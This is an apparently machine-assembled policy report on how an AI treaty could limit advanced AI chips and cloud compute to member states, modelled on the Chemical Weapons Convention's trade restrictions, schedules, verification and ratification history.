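# Restricting Advanced Chips and Cloud Computing to Members of an AI Treaty, on the Model of the Chemical Weapons Convention

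## The chemical weapons treaty, AI chips and the proposal to link them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, and nearly every state now belongs to it. Members also may not sell the most dangerous listed chemicals to states that have not joined, and may sell some others to those states only under certain conditions. Some proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would apply similar trade rules to advanced computer chips. Only states that joined could buy the chips or rent time on them.

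### The ban and the organisation that checks it

Article I of the treaty, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Members also may not make military preparations to use them or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. They must destroy their existing weapons and the plants that made them within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, a deadline that fell in 2007, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. The United States finished destroying the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023.

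Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Shells, bombs and other equipment designed to spread such chemicals also count. Phosgene is therefore lawful in a tank at a plastics factory but not in an artillery shell. A ban of this kind leaves a large civilian industry alone, but someone has to check what the industry is doing.

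The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees compliance with the convention. Members declare their relevant chemicals and plants to the OPCW, and its inspectors visit the declared sites. Any member that suspects a breach may also request a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. If a member breaks the rules, the OPCW can suspend its rights and privileges, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or refer the case to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

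Membership does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined in September 2013 and declared a stockpile, most of which other states shipped abroad and destroyed under OPCW verification. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and that OPCW investigators had in several cases identified the Syrian armed forces of the time as the users of chemical weapons. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. By November 2025 the inspectors had visited four sites that Syria had declared earlier and 15 others that they suspected of involvement in chemical weapons activities. By then the OPCW had enough information to consider that Syria had failed to declare at least two locations.

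### The three schedules

The CWC sorts the chemicals it singles out for monitoring into three lists, called schedules, based on how useful each chemical would be in a weapon and how much civilian industry needs it. In the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the criteria for Schedule 1, the strictest list, include a high potential for prohibited use and "little or no use" for permitted purposes. A chemical can meet the first criterion because it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, because its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent, or because it is the ingredient for the last step in making one.

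The examples below come from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, a public guide to the lists.

| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Civilian use of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals that have served, or could easily serve, as weapons and have very few peaceful uses | Saxitoxin, a nerve poison that occurs in shellfish | Reference standard in tests for shellfish poisoning; neurological research |
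| 2 | Ingredients for weapons, and some weapons agents, with a number of commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Water-based inks, dyes and some resins |
| 3 | Chemicals that can serve as weapons or help to make them, but which industry uses widely | Phosgene, a choking gas | Polycarbonate and polyurethane plastics |

Controls loosen from the first list to the third. A member may produce no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time, while makers of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, face no such limit. Limits on trade with non-members also differ by schedule. Members must also declare any plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals in total, and they have declared thousands of these sites.

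Members can amend the schedules. Four new entries on Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents, took effect in 2020, according to NTI. A chip treaty would need to revise its lists far more often, because chipmakers release faster products every year or two.

### Who belongs

A state becomes a member, or State party, when it ratifies the treaty or accedes to it. Signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations, so a signatory that has not ratified is still a non-party. In the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025), the count on 15 August 2025 was 193 States parties and four states outside:

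- Israel, which signed on the first day, 13 January 1993, and has not ratified
- Egypt
- North Korea
- South Sudan

The last three have neither signed nor joined. The total was still 193 when the members met in The Hague in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report by the Russian state news agency, so the same four are very probably still outside. (The United Nations also has 193 members, but this is a coincidence. The CWC's number includes the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, none of which is a UN member state.)

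The four non-members differ in how much contact they have with the OPCW. Israel sent six observers to the 2024 members' conference, where its ambassador spoke, and South Sudan sent two. The OPCW is in contact with Egyptian diplomats. North Korea did not formally answer any of the OPCW's approaches in the year to August 2025.

### Advanced AI chips

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models and powerful enough to fall under export controls. Training is when a model learns from data, and running it, which engineers call inference, is when it answers users. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding enormous tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does many in parallel. The best-known example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

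United States export rules measure such chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 (990 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,980 trillion operations a second, but the TPP is the same (1,980 × 8). The rules include bit length because otherwise a manufacturer could change a chip's score just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value.

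TPP measures a chip's maximum rated arithmetic performance. It leaves out how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a great deal for running models. Nvidia's H20, which was designed for sale in China under the American limits, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. A treaty that defined controlled goods by TPP alone would therefore miss some quite useful chips.

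The most capable models of the day, known as frontier models, need these chips in very large numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. As a rough illustration, if an H100 sustains 40% of its rated speed in practice, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds (about 1,600 years) to train the model. Ten thousand chips working together would need about two months. A frontier model is also too big to fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so the developer has to spread it over many chips. Developers still need many chips after training, because a popular model answers millions of people at once.

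Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2, released in 2019, and in 2024 Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Such a training run would need tens of millions of H100s or equivalent chips and draw about five gigawatts of electricity. That is a projection, but even GPT-4 needed far more hardware than a university or small company could assemble unnoticed.

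A customer can get this computing power by buying chips or by renting them. Chips bought for the customer's own data centre usually cross a border and pass through customs. A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google sends data and programs over the network and receives the results the same way. This is the usual form of remote access, which means using chips without possessing them. The chips may be in Virginia and the customer in another country, so nothing passes through customs. A rule that covered only the sale of chips would still allow customers to rent them.

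### A short list of suppliers

A members-only rule, under which members supply a good or service only to one another, is effective only if the members control most of the supply. The supply of advanced AI chips depends on companies in a few places. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and AMD and Google, also American, design most of the rest outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. It prints the finest circuit patterns with machines made only by ASML, in the Netherlands. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese companies supply much of the other chipmaking equipment and many of the materials. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them.

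Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the civilian goods with nuclear uses that exporting states jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. By that measure, a small group of governments could enforce a rule on chips more easily than earlier governments could enforce one on nuclear equipment. But with so few suppliers, the rule would also depend on a few governments, and one of them could make it fail by staying out.

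### The free-rider problem

Treaties against shared dangers are prone to what economists call free-riding, in which a state that stays out benefits from the members' restraint without accepting the same burdens. In the chemical case, a non-party is safer because its neighbours have destroyed their arsenals, yet it admits no inspectors to its factories and pays nothing towards the OPCW. Under an AI treaty, the members might delay or forgo dangerous systems and open their data centres to inspection. A non-party would share in the reduced risk of a disaster, and its companies could win the business that members' companies had given up.

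Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 100 from the restraint of all other states and 2 from its own, and that the burdens of membership take away 10. The state has 100 outside the treaty and 100 + 2 − 10 = 92 inside, so it stays out, although it wants the treaty to exist. If every state reasons this way, there is no treaty. Now suppose the members refuse to supply non-members with something valuable, and the state would lose 15 by going without it. It would have only 85 outside, so joining becomes the better choice. The state benefits from other states' restraint whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect its decision. It joins when the safety it gains from its own restraint, plus what it would lose by exclusion, exceeds the burdens of membership.

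A single state with a strong AI industry can do more harm outside an AI treaty than these sums include, because it may build the system that the members agreed not to build. That would reduce the 100 for everybody.

Members can also free-ride by not paying their contributions. In November 2026 the OPCW's new head told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters report, attributes the gap largely to the United States, which, according to one expert, had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution by October. The OPCW planned to pause its operational activities in December. A members-only rule does not deter non-payment, because a member in arrears keeps its access to the goods.

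### The proposal

States would agree a treaty on AI with obligations such as safety rules for frontier models and inspections of large data centres. Members would also promise to supply advanced AI chips, and large-scale remote access to them, only to other members, so a state that wanted the chips would have to accept the obligations. Belfield sketches one version, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without the certificate could not import state-of-the-art chips. Other authors have since written fuller treaty drafts. Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many scattered sites, and he expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

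No AI treaty of this kind is in force. The existing limits on the chip trade are national export controls, chiefly those of the United States. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations.

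## How the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties

The convention's trade rules are in its Verification Annex, which also governs declarations and inspections. Members may supply Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals only to one another. They may supply Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party if its government gives a written assurance about their use. The rules cover "transfers", not just sales, so they also apply to a free sample that one laboratory sends to another.

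### Schedule 1: members only

A member may send a Schedule 1 chemical abroad only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (such as testing gas masks and antidotes). These provisions appear in *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The recipient may not retransfer the chemical to any third state, even another member. Without this rule, a nerve agent bought for a laboratory in one state could be lawfully resold through a series of others.

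The one-tonne limit on a member's holdings covers imports as well as domestic production, so a state cannot avoid it by buying from several suppliers.

Both governments must notify the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, its permanent staff, at least 30 days before a shipment. They must also declare each year's transfers within 90 days of the year's end, giving the quantity, recipient and purpose of each. The checklist in the OPCW's *General Obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2001) contains one exception, for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Since 31 October 1999, governments sending 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes have been able to give notice as late as the time of the transfer.

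The convention bars its members from transferring Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties, whatever promises or certificates the non-parties provide. Non-parties lose little trade as a result, because these chemicals have few civilian uses.

### Schedule 2: certificates for three years, then a ban

In the treaty's first three years, a member could supply Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party whose government provided an end-use certificate. Since 29 April 2000, the treaty has banned such transfers even with a certificate, requiring that Schedule 2 chemicals "shall only be transferred to or received from States Parties".

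The ban therefore covers both exports to non-parties and imports from them. A textile mill in a non-party can no longer buy thiodiglycol for its dyes from a member, and a chemical company there can no longer sell it to members. The three-year delay gave companies time to find other suppliers and customers, and gave governments time to join before their industries lost this trade.

Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals with one another in any quantity and without advance notice. The OPCW tracks this trade through annual declarations, as Rautenbach and Kumar, two of its staff, explain in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

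Read literally, the ban would have stopped the sale of many ordinary products, since thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks. On 17 May 2000, 18 days after the ban began, the members' annual conference agreed exemptions in a decision, the OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000). The ban does not apply to:

- products containing 1% or less of a toxic chemical from part A of Schedule 2, such as the incapacitating agent BZ
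- products containing 10% or less of an ingredient from part B, such as thiodiglycol
- consumer goods in packaging for retail sale or individual use

The first two limits cap concentration but not total quantity. A member's company may sell Egypt an ink with 8% thiodiglycol but not one with 12%. The exemption would cover a sale of 100 tonnes of the weaker ink, which would contain eight tonnes of thiodiglycol. The buyer would have to extract the chemical, though, and an order that large might well attract attention. The members said they wanted to keep the "technical and possible security aspects" of such sales under review.

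### Schedule 3: trade with a certificate

A member may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party if it obtains an end-use certificate from that state. The certificate must state:

- that the chemicals will serve only purposes that the convention permits
- that nobody will retransfer them
- their types and quantities
- their end use or uses
- the names and addresses of the end users

The importing state must issue the certificate, so a letter from the buyer is not enough. The exporting member must take "the necessary measures to ensure" that the chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. The certificate alone does not meet this obligation. The annex requires it as one of the measures, and each government decides what the others should be.

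Once the chemicals arrive, enforcement is weak. The OPCW has no general right to inspect factories in a state that has not joined. If the exporting member learns that the buyer has broken the assurance, it can refuse further sales, but it cannot get the chemicals back.

At their conference in May 2001, the members also made exemptions for Schedule 3 chemicals. Under the OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001), an exporter needs no certificate for a product containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or for retail goods. Any member may apply stricter rules.

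### Why Schedule 3 has no ban

The convention left open whether the certificate would be enough. Its members had to consider by 29 April 2002, five years after it entered into force, whether to establish "other measures" on Schedule 3 trade with non-parties. The obvious candidate was a ban like the one on Schedule 2 trade.

The conference took up the question a year early, in the same decision of May 2001, but neither adopted a ban nor ruled one out. It reminded members to demand certificates and urged them to pass the necessary national laws. It also asked the Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 members, to consider whether other measures were necessary and to report to the next annual session. According to the decision's preamble, such measures help prevent the spread of chemical weapons and bring more states into the treaty.

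The members did not go on to ban exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties. At their 2013 review of the treaty, they referred to prohibitions on trade with non-parties only for Schedules 1 and 2, as Rautenbach and Kumar note. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) still describes the Schedule 3 offence as exporting to a non-party without "appropriate assurance" about use.

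The 2001 decision gives no reasons for keeping the basic rule, but the treaty's drafting probably explains much of it. The Schedule 2 ban had a start date in the text and took effect without another vote. For Schedule 3, the members had only promised to consider the matter, so the certificate rule continued unless they agreed on something else. Agreement would also have been harder to reach because industry uses these chemicals in bulk. Triethanolamine, for example, goes into cosmetics and cement. Members' exporters would have lost sales under a ban, and as more states joined the treaty, there were fewer non-parties for a ban to affect.

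Countries negotiating an AI treaty would face a similar choice over chips with large civilian markets. If they put off a ban until a later review, the weaker rule they adopt in the meantime may well become permanent.

### From the treaty to the exporter

The Verification Annex binds states, but most people who ship chemicals work for companies. Article VII of the treaty therefore requires each member to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the member itself may not do. Each member must back these prohibitions with criminal penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad.

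In the United States, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998. An executive order of June 1999 gave the Commerce Department authority to write the detailed rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *About the CWC*. Because of this delay, exporters' reports on Schedule 1 shipments made in 1997 and 1998 were not due until August 1999, although the treaty had been in force since April 1997.

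Under the 2011 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, a company that exports any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical to another member needs a licence and must notify the Bureau (BIS) at least 45 days ahead. The notice gives the quantity in grams, the purpose, and the recipient's name and address. BIS then tells the company the earliest date it may ship. The government must itself notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, so the 45-day deadline gives it 15 days to handle the company's notice.

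A company exporting a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-party must obtain a certificate from the importing government. One certificate can cover several shipments to the same buyer, up to the total quantity it states. The American wording is somewhat stricter than the treaty's because it rules out passing the chemical to any other end user or end use, including through resale inside the importing country. The company must send BIS a copy no later than seven days after the export, by which time the goods may already have arrived. But the certificate does not replace any export licence the sale requires, and BIS reviews licence applications before the export.

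The 2011 rules name the foreign agencies that may issue certificates for only two places, Israel and Taiwan. Unlike Israel, Taiwan has been unable to join the convention, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and American exporters treat it as a destination outside the convention. Taiwan's exclusion would be a much larger problem for a treaty on AI chips, since Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Such a treaty would have to give Taiwan a status of its own or cut members off from their main supplier.

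### How many members have passed the laws

The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) counts the members whose laws contain the trade rules. By 31 July 2024, 138 of the 193 members (72%) had fully prohibited the activities with scheduled chemicals that the treaty bars, meaning that their laws covered Schedule 1, Schedule 2 and the Schedule 3 certificate. Another 12 had prohibited them in part, and the remaining 43 had no such prohibition on record. The report also counts 137 members with full criminal penalties.

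The 43 members that do not report complete laws include Chad and Haiti, while China, Germany and India do report them, so the 43 probably account for a smaller share of chemical trade than of membership. But smugglers could still move chemicals through any one member with weak controls and a working port.

According to the OPCW, the number of members with laws that fully equipped them to report Schedule 2 trade rose from 98 in 2013 to 133 by July 2025. For Schedule 3 trade, it rose from 98 to 134. All these figures depend on what governments tell the organisation. By July 2025, 27 members had either passed no implementing law or not informed the OPCW of one, and only nine of them answered its 2025 request for an update.

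National laws also lag behind changes to the schedules. Five years after the 2020 additions to Schedule 1 took effect, 82 members had put them into national law and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Some countries copy the schedules into their own statutes and have to amend those statutes after each change, while others refer directly to the treaty's list. A chip treaty would need its members to refer directly to its list, because several generations of chips would come out during a five-year delay.

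### Matching exports with imports

Every member sends the OPCW an annual declaration of how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each country. The Technical Secretariat compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. In an example from the OPCW (2022), one member declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another member, which declares that it imported 20 tonnes. The 35-tonne difference is called a transfer discrepancy. The Secretariat writes to both governments and encourages them to check their figures and consult each other.

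Discrepancies between members' declarations are very common. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports OPCW figures for 2019. Members declared 1,603 transfers between one another that year, 817 of them above the declaration thresholds. Declarations did not match for 581 of those 817 transfers (about 71%), involving 92 members. Earlier years had similar rates.

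Most of the known causes are mundane. Rautenbach and Kumar list these:

- laws that do not let the authorities collect the data
- traders, manufacturers and customs officers who do not know the rules
- different ways of declaring mixtures
- different understandings of "import" and "export"
- shipments that leave in December and arrive in January
- clerical errors and confusion over units of weight

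In 2017 the OPCW signed an agreement with the World Customs Organization, and the two bodies now train customs officers together.

In 2008, the members tried to remove the confusion over "import" and "export". For declarations of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, an export is now "the physical movement of scheduled chemicals out of the territory" of a member, or any other place under its control, into another state. Goods in transit do not count. Suppose a trader in Singapore buys triethanolamine in Germany and sells it to a factory in Kenya, and the drums change ships in Rotterdam. Commercial records might name Singapore as the buyer or the Netherlands as the place of arrival. Under the definition, Germany declares an export to Kenya, Kenya declares an import from Germany, and Singapore and the Netherlands declare nothing.

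The members adopted this definition "solely for the purposes of submitting declarations", so it does not settle what counts as a "transfer" under the trade bans. The definition would also be a poor model for cloud computing, where a customer abroad can use a chip that never moves.

The exporting and importing states' declarations fail to match for some 70% of the larger trades, so a real diversion to a weapons programme would be hard to pick out from the errors, though a mismatch is not itself evidence of diversion. Declarations cannot be matched at all for Schedule 3 sales to non-parties, because the importing state has no duty to declare anything to the OPCW. The only safeguards on these sales are the certificate and the exporting member's own checks.

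### One exporter in 1999 and today

Suppose a company in Germany sells 40 tonnes each of undiluted thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) and undiluted triethanolamine (Schedule 3) to a buyer in India and a buyer in Egypt. Germany and India were members in 1999 and still are, while Egypt has never joined. The table covers only the treaty's rules, and national licences may also apply. Members disagree about how far they may restrict trade with one another.

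| Shipment | 1999 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol to India | Allowed; both governments declare it | The same |
| Thiodiglycol to Egypt | Allowed with an Egyptian government certificate; only Germany declares it | Forbidden |
| Triethanolamine to India | Allowed; both governments declare it | The same |
| Triethanolamine to Egypt | Allowed with an Egyptian government certificate; only Germany declares it | The same |

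Only the rule for selling thiodiglycol to Egypt has changed. The sale is now illegal whatever assurances the Egyptian government gives, although the German company could still sell Egypt a product with 10% thiodiglycol or less. For triethanolamine, Egypt still has to provide the certificate, unless the product contains 30% or less.

The Egyptian buyer might try to obtain the thiodiglycol through a trader in another member state. The treaty forbids that state to let the chemical go on to Egypt, but if the state has not put the ban into its own law, the trader may commit no offence there. The OPCW's matching of declarations might not reveal the sale either, because Germany would declare 40 tonnes exported and the trader's country would declare 40 tonnes imported. The onward shipment would be discovered only if the trader's government recorded and declared it, or if somebody noticed the chemical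 in Egypt.

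## Whether trade restrictions brought states into the chemical weapons treaty

All but four states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its members restrict trade in scheduled chemicals with those four. These restrictions may have led some states to join. But states also joined for their own security, because other states pressed them to, or because the OPCW helped them with the legal work. Many members hardly trade in scheduled chemicals.

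### Barrett's argument

The economist Scott Barrett studies how treaties, mostly environmental ones, can overcome free-riding. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an effective climate treaty must simultaneously attract broad participation, make its members comply, and require large cuts in emissions. In his view, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did none of these. The United States stayed out, and China and India took part only because the protocol did not require them to cut emissions.

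A trade restriction can encourage states to join a treaty. Without one, each state does best to free-ride whatever the others do, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If members refuse to trade with non-members, a state's best choice depends on how many others have joined, because staying out means losing five trading partners if the treaty has five members and 150 if it has 150. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy that draws on Barrett, describes the result as a coordination problem with more than one stable outcome. Everyone may stay out or everyone may join, and in either case no state gains by changing its choice alone.

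Members lose trade too. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a later version of Barrett's model that takes this into account. In a simplified form, let N be the number of states and z the number of other states that have joined. A state that joins loses its trade with the N − z − 1 states still outside. A state that stays out loses its trade with the z states inside. If each lost partner costs a state g, and joining has a net cost of C apart from trade, then joining pays when:

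g × z − g × (N − z − 1) > C

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 101 states, g = 0.5 and C = 10. A state benefits from joining only if more than 60 of the other 100 have joined. If 50 have joined, its trade losses are the same inside and outside the treaty, so joining would leave it worse off by C. The first members therefore need a reason to join other than avoiding trade losses.

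The restriction also has to be credible, meaning that members would carry it out. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs that the United States imposed on imported steel in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both American parties hoped to win in the 2004 election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start, so the EU never had to impose them.

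If states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid its trade restrictions, trade figures would not show this. That makes the restrictions' influence harder to judge, because small trade losses among non-parties could mean either that the restrictions mattered little or that they persuaded nearly every state to join.

Barrett warns that potent trade restrictions "may lack credibility and legitimacy". Banning a larger trade hurts the outsider more, but also the members' own exporters, who can lobby against it. The CWC's members gave up their small Schedule 2 trade with non-parties, but never agreed to give up the much larger trade in Schedule 3 chemicals.

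### An illustrative joining rule

A simpler rule is enough for a state that mostly buys the restricted goods and would lose little trade with outsiders by joining. It is an illustration and comes from neither Barrett nor the treaty. The state joins if

s × V × (1 − r) > C

where:

- s is the members' share of the world's supply
- V is the value to the state of the restricted trade
- r is the part of the lost supply that the state could replace, by making the goods itself, using substitutes or buying more from other non-parties
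- C is the net cost of joining, which is the burden of membership minus any benefit the state gets from its own membership

Suppose V is 100, r is 0.2 and C is 30. The state would lose 80 if the members controlled the whole supply, so it joins once they control more than 30/80, or 37.5%, of it. If V is only 10, the most the state can lose is 8, which is less than C, so it stays out however many suppliers join the treaty.

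In the chemical case, s became large early because most of the big chemical exporters joined in the 1990s. V was small for most states because the treaty fully bans only the trade in chemicals with limited civilian uses. On these assumptions, the ban should have changed the decision mainly for states that had a chemical industry and little to lose by joining. It should have had little effect on a state that thought it needed chemical weapons, or on one that bought almost no Schedule 2 chemicals.

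### Accessions before and after April 2000

The table compares membership over time with the start of the certificate rules in April 1997 and of the ban on Schedule 2 trade in April 2000. The May 1998 count is calculated from *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French 1999), which reports 166 signatories, 59 of which had not ratified. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence 2005) gives the counts from the end of 2002 to February 2005. The two figures for 2000 are approximate.

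| Date | Members | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | 87 | The treaty enters into force |
| May 1998 | 107 | |
| 29 April 2000 | About 130 | The Schedule 2 ban begins |
| End of 2000 | About 140 | |
| End of 2002 | 147 | |
| October 2003 | 154 | The OPCW adopts a plan to recruit the remaining states |
| February 2005 | 167 | |
| August 2025 | 193 | |

About 45% of today's members had ratified before any of the trade rules applied, and about two thirds had joined by the day the ban began. The rules may still have had an effect, because the 1993 text set the ban for three years after the treaty's entry into force, which gave governments time to act in advance. Malaysia and Colombia both ratified in April 2000, the last month before the ban, possibly to beat the deadline. But two ratifications in a month were hardly a rush, since about one state a month had joined over the previous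 two years.

The years after the ban took effect fit the theory less well. Only about seven states joined in 2001 and 2002, although the ban was fully in force and the members' share of world supply was higher than ever. Then 20 joined between the end of 2002 and February 2005, so the earlier slowdown cannot simply mean that every willing state had already joined. Something other than the trade rules must have changed around 2003.

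### The American debate of 1997

The United States signed the convention in January 1993, but it could not ratify it without the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Senate debated ratification in April 1997, just before the convention entered into force. Supporters argued that the trade rules would hurt American chemical companies if the country stayed out.

The United States had pressed for those rules. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing of 15 April 1997, Senator Joseph Biden said that Presidents Reagan and Bush had insisted on the sanctions that the industry now faced. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a campaign document from the Federation of American Scientists, likewise said that restrictions meant for "rogue states" would fall on American companies. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told the senators that allies that had ratified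 the treaty would have to apply the controls to the United States.

In September 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 190 member companies, estimated that the Schedule 2 ban would affect $600 million a year in American exports. At the hearing its president, Frederick Webber, corrected the estimate to $500–600 million in two-way trade, which included imports. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, pointed out that in March the association had put lost sales at no more than $227 million.

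These sums were all small compared with the industry's total exports, which Webber put at more than $60 billion a year. The original $600 million was about 1% of that, and $227 million was less than 0.4%. Webber called his estimate the "tip of the iceberg", but he did not say how large the rest was.

Helms also said that a single pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the new figure, and that the United States sold it almost entirely to countries that had not ratified and were not going to. Amiton is on Schedule 2, but the ban binds only members, so the United States could have kept selling it to other non-parties if it had stayed out of the treaty. Webber did not have the numbers with him and promised an analysis, which the committee had not received when it printed the record.

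If Helms was right about the buyers, ratification would have hurt the amiton trade more than staying out. As a member, the United States would have had to stop selling to those buyers in April 2000. In Barrett's model, this loss of trade with states outside the treaty is a cost of membership. A fair estimate of the treaty's effect on exports would have subtracted it, but none of the figures exchanged at the hearing did.

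Other opponents mostly argued about issues other than lost exports. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) objects that dangerous states had not joined, that nobody could verify the ban, and that up to 8,000 companies would face new paperwork, but it does not mention lost exports. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* accepts that the association's companies would face stricter export limits if the United States did not ratify, but treats this as a reason to distrust the industry's support, suggesting that the companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the senators that he was outraged by such charges.

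The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force. It is hard to say how many of those votes depended on exports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter in which Webber warned the Senate that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". But when his association's board wrote to the Senate's majority leader on 15 April, it called the treaty a natural extension of American policy and did not mention lost sales. Senator Chuck Hagel told the witnesses that commerce mattered to him far less than national security.

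Companies seem to have worried more about other parts of the treaty. A law firm's 1997 advice to its clients, reproduced in FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, ranks the loss of trade secrets and intrusive inspections as the most troublesome points and describes trade restrictions as "less serious". The ban was also still three years away when the senators voted, so a government that cared only about Schedule 2 exports could have waited, which suggests that the ban was not decisive. The trade rules had some influence, because they gave the treaty's supporters a useful argument and a large industry a reason to lobby for ratification, but this is well short of proof that the United States would otherwise have stayed out.

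### Security and geography

For other countries, the most careful early study is by Zanders and French, written a year before the ban began. In their view, whether a state had reason to care about access to chemicals depended on how close it was to a conflict in which chemical weapons played a part.

Trade restrictions made no difference to the states at the centre of the Arab-Israeli conflict, because their security concerns outweighed any loss of dyes or flame retardants. Several Arab governments saw chemical weapons as their answer to Israel's nuclear weapons and refused to give them up unless Israel joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel saw the Arab chemical arsenals as part of a larger threat to its existence.

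Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia ratified although the Arab League had called on its members to wait. According to Zanders and French, these three and South Africa were the main traders in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in their part of the world, and ratifying spared the three North African economies from the coming embargo. The joining rule predicts an effect on states like these. But Zanders and French infer the motive from the trade pattern and do not quote any of the three governments giving it as a reason. The Gulf monarchies, which also ignored the Arab League, had an obvious security motive as well, because they relied on outside powers for protection and the treaty promised help to any member that faced a chemical attack.

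The best direct evidence comes from Central Africa, where nobody faced a chemical threat. Several governments there said that their decision to sign owed much to Article XI, which commits members not to hamper one another's economic and technological development in peaceful chemistry. Cameroon and Kenya, which drew a strong link between the treaty and their own development, had ratified by 1998. These governments wanted trade and technology from other members, and they complained that some exporters kept extra controls on members too. So they were responding to a promised benefit of joining, and it is less clear that they feared a penalty for staying out.

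Some neighbouring rivals dealt with the security problem before joining the treaty. Argentina, Brazil and Chile promised one another in 1991 to give up chemical weapons, and India and Pakistan did the same in 1992. Nearly all of South America had ratified by May 1998. India ratified and declared a stockpile, and Pakistan then ratified. Zanders and French argue that the mutual promises made this possible because neither side had to fear disarming alone. They think economic incentives can add to a state's willingness to join under such conditions.

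### The late joiners

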